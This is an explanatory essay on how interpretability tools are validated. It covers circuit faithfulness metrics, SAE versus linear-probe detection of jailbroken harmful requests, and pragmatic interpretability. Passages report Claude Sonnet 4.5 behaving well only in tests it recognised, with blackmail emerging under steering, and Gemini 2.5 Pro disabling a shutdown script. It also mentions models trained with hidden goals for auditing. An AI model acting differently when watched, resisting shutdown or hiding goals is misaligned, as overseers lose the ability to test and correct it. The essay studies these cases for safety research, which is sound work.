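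On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits and the best EAP-IG circuits were both 100 per cent accurate, but the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. The results for image models are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7 per cent of the time, ordinary circuits 60 per cent and certified circuits 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that certified circuits better capture the concept. But they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. In addition, a circuit that is right far more often than the model doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on those photographs.

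Anani and colleagues state that the certification guarantee is relative to a dataset and a set of permitted edits. It also depends on the discovery method. A method that returned the same ten attention heads regardless of the data would pass perfectly. Certification can therefore remove the effect of a few examples on the result, but it can't show that the discovery method has the right target.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

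A faithfulness test replaces signals outside the circuit, but components inside the circuit read some of those signals, so they receive inputs they wouldn't get in normal operation. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They suspect that a circuit can score highly because the replaced signals disrupt it little, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour badly.

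The team compared circuits of equal size on two measures, faithfulness and held-out agreement. Faithfulness is how close the circuit's probabilities for the possible answers are to the full model's on 100 prompts. The team calculated it separately with activations outside the circuit replaced by activations from other prompts (resampling), by averages and by zeros. Held-out agreement is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. For the date task, the team instead counted how often the circuit gave a later year. Two circuits are misranked when the one with lower held-out agreement has higher faithfulness.

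The experiment began with reference circuits for 14 tasks. Researchers had identified four of these in ordinary language models, and the other ten came from the networks with planted circuits by Gupta and colleagues. Geng and colleagues exchanged between one component and 75 per cent of each circuit for components outside it, which kept the size constant. No discovery algorithm chose these candidates, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. For the four ordinary models' tasks, these are the shares of candidate pairs that faithfulness misranked, with the average loss of held-out agreement in percentage points:

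| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the date task, when activations were replaced with zeros, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness did slightly worse than chance. With resampling, misrankings were rarer. The median loss was 1 percentage point, and the loss was 5 points or more in 333 of 2,879 misrankings. Each circuit was run on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so for a task with one answer per prompt, 1 point is only three answers out of 300.

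The team then compared circuits from four discovery methods, including EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC. On the same four tasks, faithfulness with resampling misranked 13 to 24 per cent of pairs of circuits from the same method, with average losses of 0.9 to 2 points. Two other formulas for faithfulness had similar error rates.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 clear misrankings and gave both circuits in each pair some of the signals from the model's normal run. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair on one group of prompts and checked the successful sets on another. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The replaced signals clearly influence the rankings. But a search with up to 50 attempts might overturn some correct rankings too, and Geng and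 colleagues concede that the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

### What "worse" means

Geng and colleagues count the circuit with the lower held-out agreement as worse, even if it is the reference circuit. They use the reference circuits only as starting points and to set the size. This is sensible, because the reference circuits, which people identified, vary in quality. The one for "who receives the object" agrees with its model 99 per cent of the time, while the one for Python documentation agrees only 34 per cent of the time. Three of the four discovery methods also found circuits that did better on average.

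Geng and colleagues rely on people's judgement when they defend held-out agreement as a measure. They point out that most reference circuits score highly on it, and that the score generally falls as they replace more of the circuit. For example, agreement on "who receives the object" drops from 99 to 48 per cent when they replace three-quarters of the circuit. For the ordinary models, this argument assumes that the people who identified the reference circuits were largely right.

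Held-out agreement also comes from runs with replaced signals, so it has its own context distortion. When faithfulness with zeros and agreement with resampling rank two circuits differently, the disagreement alone doesn't show which procedure is better. For example, on one benchmark task, edited circuits got higher faithfulness than the planted one in 72 per cent of comparisons with zeros, although their held-out agreement was on average 61 points lower in those cases. This isn't decisive evidence against faithfulness with zeros, because Gupta and colleagues didn't train the planted circuits to withstand zero ablation, which removes any constant that other components add to the output.

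Even with the same replacement, the two measures can legitimately rank circuits differently. Suppose the model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.6 and "Ben" 0.4. One circuit gives 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives 0.49 and 0.51. The first circuit agrees with the model's answer. The second favors "Ben", but its probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence (the measure Geng and colleagues use) of 0.02 against 0.56. Which circuit is worse depends on whether someone needs the circuit to match the model's answers or its confidence.

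Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism, so they have shown only that faithfulness scores can misrank circuits on how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. This still matters to anyone who uses such a score to find circuits that give the model's answers, because it can lead them to reject a better circuit they already have.

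### Errors against a known value

Interpretability measurements can disagree even when the quantity being measured is well defined. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an attempt to measure how much each part of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, contributed to the model's activations along a direction associated with refusal. The contributions of the attention heads, the multilayer perceptrons and the initial word embedding should have added up to the total along that direction, but their sum was 3.05 times that total.

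OLMo-3 rescales the output of each block before adding it to the token's activations, and the calculation had left this step out. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. The original check missed the error because it accepted any ratio above 0.90. Reblitz-Richardson then added an upper limit of 1.10. The model's own computation fixes the correct total, so the first result was a measurement error.

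The other five problems in the paper are less straightforward:

- At one token, directions known to belong to a "moral" subspace scored lower than a benchmark from random directions, so a low score there couldn't show that a direction was absent.
- In Qwen and Llama, a few huge activations made random directions look so similar to meaningful ones that comparing the two was uninformative.
- A huge activation in Llama seemed likely to distort measurements at the token where the model decides whether to refuse, but it turned out to affect other tokens.
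- Arguments for compliance seemed unable to reverse refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, with no reversals in seven cases, but a graded series of stronger arguments reversed six out of ten.
- Llama and OLMo seemed to differ by 1.03 on a measure of whether it is easier to induce refusal than to undo it. The gap was only 0.26 at an earlier layer, before Llama had settled on its answer.

The last problem is partly one of definition, because the measure has no single value until someone specifies the layer. All six examples come from one research programme, and each is based on one or two models.

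### What a fully specified circuit is

The effect of a specified replacement on a specified prompt has a defined value. The average effect over a distribution of prompts does too, provided the distribution is specified, as it is by "the prompts the generator produces" but not by "sentences about giving". A sample of prompts gives only an estimate of that average. Both quantities are defined independently of edge attribution patching (EAP), so EAP can be inaccurate about either.

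Defining a circuit also requires a rule for selecting connections based on these effects. If the rule is "whatever EAP-IG returns with these settings on these prompts", the circuit is a procedure-defined quantity, like a Rockwell hardness number, and a different discovery method defines a different circuit. A certified circuit is also defined by its procedure, which includes the random omissions and the vote.

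The rule could instead state a requirement, such as "the smallest set of connections that gives the model's answer on 99 per cent of these prompts when all other connections carry values from these altered prompts". This doesn't name a search method, so returning an unnecessarily large circuit counts as an error. However, the requirement may have several solutions, as in the OR network, and checking that a circuit is the smallest is rarely feasible. The reference circuit for "who receives the object" has 963 connections.

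Neither rule locates the mechanism in a model with redundant pathways, but a shared procedure would at least make results comparable. Miller and colleagues compared seven research teams, each of which followed a different procedure.

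## Validating a tool by its usefulness for a stated purpose

A safety team that uses an SAE to catch harmful requests needs to know how many it catches and how many harmless requests it flags by mistake. Anyone can check both figures without knowing whether the SAE has found the model's true features, so the tool can pass or fail a practical test even if nobody has settled what "feature" refers to. Such a test counts as validation in metrology, provided that the team also shows that its requirements for these figures are adequate for the intended use.

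To make the test definite, the team has to state:

- the purpose, such as choosing which requests human reviewers will read
- the population of cases, such as all requests to one chatbot in a month
- the requirement, such as catching 85 per cent of harmful requests with at most 1,200 flags
- the comparison method, usually the cheapest existing way to do the job

The team can then compare two SAEs that share no dictionary entries, or an SAE with a tool that has no dictionary. The comparison method matters because a tool can meet the requirement and still be pointless. If a list of banned words already catches 85 per cent of harmful requests with few false alarms, there is little reason to train an SAE for the job.

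### A detector of harmful requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests in a month, of which 100 are harmful (all numbers here are invented). A detector flags 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches 90 harmful requests and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are right. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, it would catch 450 harmful requests and raise 5 false alarms, so about 99 per cent of its flags would be right. Both percentages are correct for their own population, but only the 8 per cent figure describes the workload of people who review the chatbot's flagged requests.

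Detector B catches 80 per cent of the harmful requests and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives 80 hits and about 100 false alarms. Of the two detectors, only A meets the requirement above, but B is the better choice if the reviewers have time for just 200 requests a month.

Both detectors depend on the label "harmful". Suppose the month's requests include 60 questions about picking locks, detector A flags 30 of them, and the chatbot's policy doesn't specify whether such questions are harmful.

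| Questions about locks count as | Harmful requests | Caught by A | Detection rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 90 | 90% | 8% |
| Harmful | 160 | 120 | 75% | 11% |

Detector A meets the 85 per cent requirement on one reading of the policy and fails it on the other. With 100 harmful requests, the detection rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Using 1,000 requests would reduce that to about 1 point, but only a more detailed policy would remove the 15-point gap between the two readings.

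Judging a tool by its usefulness therefore changes the measurand to the share of harmful requests that the tool catches, which has definitional uncertainty of its own. The change can still be an improvement, because the people who run the chatbot can look at the 60 questions and write a rule for them, whereas nobody has a comparable way to settle what counts as a feature.

### Google DeepMind's practical tests

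In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published the results of a similar test. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that uses only a few clean concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

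The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. It also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 requests came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and rewordings that the training examples didn't include.

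The comparison method was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The team scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of requests and at least 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 entries together fit them and also worked on new requests of the familiar kinds, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

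Small differences in AUROC matter when harmful requests are rare. With an AUROC of 0.999, on average 0.1 per cent of harmless requests score higher than a harmful one, which is about 100 requests in the chatbot example. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would be about 5,000.

The linear probe was clearly better for this purpose, but the result doesn't show what was wrong with the SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe usefully blends many concepts. Or the concepts may exist and the SAE may have learned them badly. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. "Harmful intent" may also be a fuzzy label that depends on the labeller's values, although they would then find it surprising that the probe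 generalised so well. They came to doubt whether even a perfect SAE should be expected to outperform the probe.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and, in December 2025, set out a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be for any use. In the vocabulary of metrology, it had been verifying SAEs without validating them. It now recommends that researchers choose an important long-term goal and then a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models. Success on the proxy task should be enough to convince them that they have made progress towards the goal. The team also recommends trying simple methods first and turning to complicated ones only when those fail.

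The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in those it recognised. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted this "steering vector" while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

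The 8 per cent figure is useful because it shows that the original 0 per cent couldn't be trusted, but it's less clear what quantity it estimates. According to Google DeepMind, several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on the vector. To say which vector gives the rate for real users, researchers would need a definition of "believes it is being tested" that covers more than the model's own remarks.

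### Known concepts and unknown ones

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests SAEs on more tasks. It notes that earlier successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier, each came from a single detailed example, and that the baselines varied in quality. Across many datasets, classifiers built on SAE entries did worse on average than logistic regression, an ordinary linear method, in every difficult condition tested. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but the paper reports no consistent gain from combining them with ordinary methods.

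In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of the team's members, Subhash and Josh, describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. They also warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues found that it was also a poor guide to the recovery of planted features.

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement in the literature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that some positive results on Gemma models came from comparing SAE classifiers with classifiers that read only the last token's activation. In another study, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank when researchers added a baseline that combines information from all the tokens. The survey adds that the choice of baseline can't explain every difference,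 because the studies also used different data and classifiers.

*ObserverBench* (2026) uses a requirement similar to the reviewers' limit on flags. An auditor can inspect only 2 per cent of the cases on a panel of programming tasks, and 1 per cent of all cases are attacks. A classifier using 127 entries from an SAE on Qwen2.5-7B missed an average of 4.67 attacks. A linear probe on the full activation missed 2.62 fewer on average, and did worse than the SAE classifier in only 1.25 per cent of 2,000 simulated populations. The result applies to one layer of one model and one way of selecting entries, and the paper doesn't extend it to safety monitoring in general.

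In all these tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who developed the theory of atomic features, argue with two co-authors in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Nanda similarly says that, in his team's experience, SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations of what a model is doing, but do worse than linear probes and steering vectors once researchers know what they are looking for.

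In the harmful-intent experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one for question marks. Only the Alpaca data contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The team removed such differences from the data before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar discoveries made by reading the texts that a linear probe responds to most strongly. SAEs are thus useful for finding such flaws, but it isn't clear that they are better than simpler tools.

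### Success on one task and failure on the next

A classifier that only looked for question marks would have done well on the uncorrected training data and then failed on a harmful question. Joshi and colleagues base their objection to purely pragmatic interpretability on cases like this. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about other cases only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. This is a requirement of identifiability, so in their view pragmatists need what their approach was meant to avoid. They also note that edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and that steering vectors can have the wrong strength on new kinds of input.

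Pragmatists can reply that they test for this directly. Smith and colleagues kept two jailbreaks out of the training data to do so, and they needed no theorem about identifiability to show that the linear probe passed. If a team can draw a random sample from the population in which it will use the tool, it can use ordinary statistics to estimate how well the tool will work on the rest of that population. For the chatbot, the team could label a random sample of last month's requests and check the detector against those labels without knowing what the detector responds to.

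The reply fails where nobody can draw such a sample. Next month's jailbreaks may not resemble last month's, and Google DeepMind mostly wants methods that will work on future models. The team acknowledges the danger with the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a tool could do well on the proxy without meeting the goal. To do that, they need some idea of what the tool responds to, so they still need a claim about the inside of the model. The claim can be much weaker than "these are the model's true features", and showing that the detector doesn't depend on question marks may be enough.

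### Purposes with no outcome to check

An auditor who searches a model for unknown dangerous behaviours can check each finding, but can't count what the search missed. Calculating Detector A's 90 per cent detection rate required someone to label the 100 harmful requests first. SAEs seem most promising for discovery, where usefulness is hardest to measure.

One solution is to plant something for researchers to find. Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal through extra training, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to uncover it. Google DeepMind recommends this exercise. The outcome is easy to check, and the task is about understanding the model. A simple method, semantic search through the training data, also did well. Like other planted answers, planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves. Google DeepMind asks for a stronger justification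 when a project relies on such artificial models.

An auditor can estimate how many troubling behaviours a model has by comparing two tools' findings, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one tool finds 20 behaviours, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first tool found two-thirds of the second tool's findings. If the tools work independently, it probably found about two-thirds of all the behaviours too, so the total would be about 30, of which the two tools have found 25. If both tools tend to miss the same behaviours, the estimate would be too low. The auditor also needs a rule for deciding when two findings are the same behaviour, and the estimate depends on that rule.

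Researchers can also make a discovery first and look for a test afterwards. A project supervised by the Google DeepMind team came across SAE entries that seemed to be active only for people and things the model could recall facts about. If that interpretation is right, changing these entries should alter whether the model gives an answer or responds "I don't know". Depending on the change, models either made up answers instead of responding "I don't know", or responded "I don't know" to simple questions. This validates the discovery, but it doesn't show what the SAE failed to find.

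If a tool has found nine out of ten planted goals, a later search that finds nothing is some evidence that the model has no goal of that kind. It provides little evidence about other kinds of goal, and the auditor needs a description of how models represent goals to decide which ones are of the same kind.

### When the score displaces understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay from May 2026, criticises the incentives that pragmatic interpretability creates. It distinguishes two ways to score research, by what researchers have learned about a model and by whether a chosen metric improved. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but researchers who do it and are scored on the metric compete with people who ignore the internals. The essay predicts that the surviving lines of research will be those that beat simple baselines, whether or not they produced any understanding.

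A Google DeepMind case study shows how strong such baselines can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They ended the investigation without using any tool that reads activations.

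The essay's main example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic built by training Claude to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that the translator could describe things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the text. The essay concludes that the method may fail on both scoreboards. Whether it does depends on what the text is used for. If an auditor uses it only to choose which conversations to investigate, an invented description is a false alarm, and the auditor can measure how often false alarms occur. If the auditor wants to report what the model was thinking, they can't measure how often descriptions are invented without a definition of what an activation contains.

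Google DeepMind anticipates part of the criticism by allowing proxy tasks about understanding, such as extracting a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. It also allows research driven by curiosity, but advises setting a time limit, after which researchers should look for an objective test. The team aims for two weeks but accepts that the best limit varies. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more wary of objective tasks, which he finds useful for a final check but not very helpful during the research. A method that improves slowly could easily fail a two-week test, and Newton could hardly have said in advance what his mechanics would be useful for. But the 2024 work on reconstruction error also focused on a metric, one that wasn't tied to any use, so giving up practical tests would not stop researchers from chasing scores.

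### Declaring the use before measuring

Practical tests can also mislead because they check too little. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) advises researchers to declare the intended use before they choose any measurements, along with the target, the units they will intervene on, the kind of access they have to the model, the size of the interventions and the range of inputs.

He describes the measurement of component effects with one equation:

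y = Ax + w

Each row of A records how much a researcher changes each component in one experiment. The list y contains the observed responses, x contains the unknown effects of the components, and w contains the part of each response that the sum of the separate effects doesn't predict. Suppose changing heads 2 and 5 by one unit each changes the output by 5, and changing head 2 by one unit and head 5 by two units changes it by 7. If w is zero, the effects are 3 per unit for head 2 and 2 per unit for head 5. In a real network, w includes sampling error and the results of components affecting each other.

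The stated purpose determines how much of w a researcher can ignore. Erramilli studied GPT-2's heads for sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. On average, removing the main heads that supply the right name lowered its lead by 0.304, and removing the heads that suppress copied names raised it by 2.270. These effects add up to a predicted rise of 1.966 when both groups are removed, but the measured rise was only 0.136 because there was little left to suppress. The separate effects are therefore enough for a researcher who plans to remove only one group, but removing both requires a term for the interaction. In tests of refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, a sum of separate effects explained 98.3 per cent of the variance in new cases, and adding 28 interactions did not detectably improve on that.

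Erramilli also shows how a successful intervention can hide a side effect. He trained a small transformer on sequences generated by two independent random processes, each with a hidden state that changes over time. The exact probability of each hidden state can be calculated from the sequence so far. The task was to move the model's estimate of the first state to a chosen value without changing its estimate of the second. The average squared error was 25.02 without intervention and 3.56 with an intervention aimed only at the first state. Erramilli then mixed some of the second state into both the measurement and the direction of the intervention, and the error still fell to 4.81.

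The mixed intervention achieved 94 per cent of the possible improvement on the target, but the unwanted movement of the second state rose from 0.037 to 0.079. The experiment doesn't show whether the mixed measurement or the mixed direction caused this increase. The increase does show that a stated requirement should include what has to stay the same. For a language model, that part of the requirement can't be complete, because nobody can name every ability that a steering vector might disturb.

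In the same experiment, a linear probe sometimes controlled the model slightly better than the exact probabilities did. Erramilli's explanation is that an intervention acts on the state represented in the transformer, which can differ from the exact probabilities. A realist could take some encouragement from this, since the more useful measurement may have been the one closer to the network's own state. But Erramilli warns against inferring a mechanism from successful control. A direction can steer a model well without representing the concept the researcher has in mind, so claiming that it represents that concept requires independent evidence.

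### Whether repeated usefulness is evidence of a real target

A tool's success at a single purpose is weak evidence about what a network contains, though success at many different purposes could be stronger evidence. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asks what an interpretability tool would need to be as good as a thermometer. He objects to a common plan for automating interpretability, in which people write explanations of parts of a network and another network is trained to write similar ones. He compares this to having people stick their fingers into things and say how hot each one is, then training a network to predict their reports.

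In Wentworth's view, a thermometer is better than such a device for two reasons. It gives a single number, which people can compare and calculate with, and that number reliably predicts other events. When two objects touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm, whatever they are made of. He concludes that people have to discover, rather than choose, which quantities are worth measuring. The hard part of building an interpretability tool would be finding a pattern in networks that a few numbers can predict across many situations.

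This standard is much higher than fitness for one purpose, and practical results that meet it could be evidence for a real target. Suppose a dictionary entry has a probability of 0.8 of succeeding at each new purpose if it corresponds to a unit the network uses, and 0.4 if it is only a convenient summary of the data (both numbers are invented). Each independent success doubles the odds in favour of the unit, so five successes multiply them by 32. If all five depend on the same accidental pattern, such as the question marks, they count as one success and only double the odds. Success at monitoring a model, steering it and predicting its behaviour on a new kind of text is therefore better evidence than success on five similar benchmarks.

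Current results don't provide much evidence of this kind. Linear probes and steering vectors have succeeded at many purposes, but researchers usually compute a new direction for each one, so these successes support the method but not any particular direction. Refusal is a partial exception. Google DeepMind cites the claim that a single direction mediates refusal, which predicts that removing this direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. A direction that tracks refusals, causes them when added and prevents them when removed has passed several tests that it could have failed. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction that controls a behaviour may combine several concepts, and that other directions may control it too.

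Two descriptions can also be equally useful for every purpose. In one of Erramilli's experiments, a compiled transformer detects whether the letter A comes just before B. One description has a unit for "A followed by B" and reads it. Another has separate units for the previous letter and the current one, and multiplies them. Both predict the detector's values perfectly, so predictive success on this task cannot show which units are real, although intervening on one unit at a time might.

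Useful theories can also be wrong about what exists. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected Newton's figure for the speed of sound using a theory that treated heat as a fluid. The correction was right, but no such fluid exists. Physicists kept the relation between pressure, density and temperature in a sound wave, which didn't depend on the fluid. Repeated success is therefore better evidence for the part of a description that produces the success than for the whole description. If a dictionary is repeatedly useful for flagging texts about jazz, that is evidence that it correctly describes which texts activate the jazz entry, but not that it assigns jazz the right direction.
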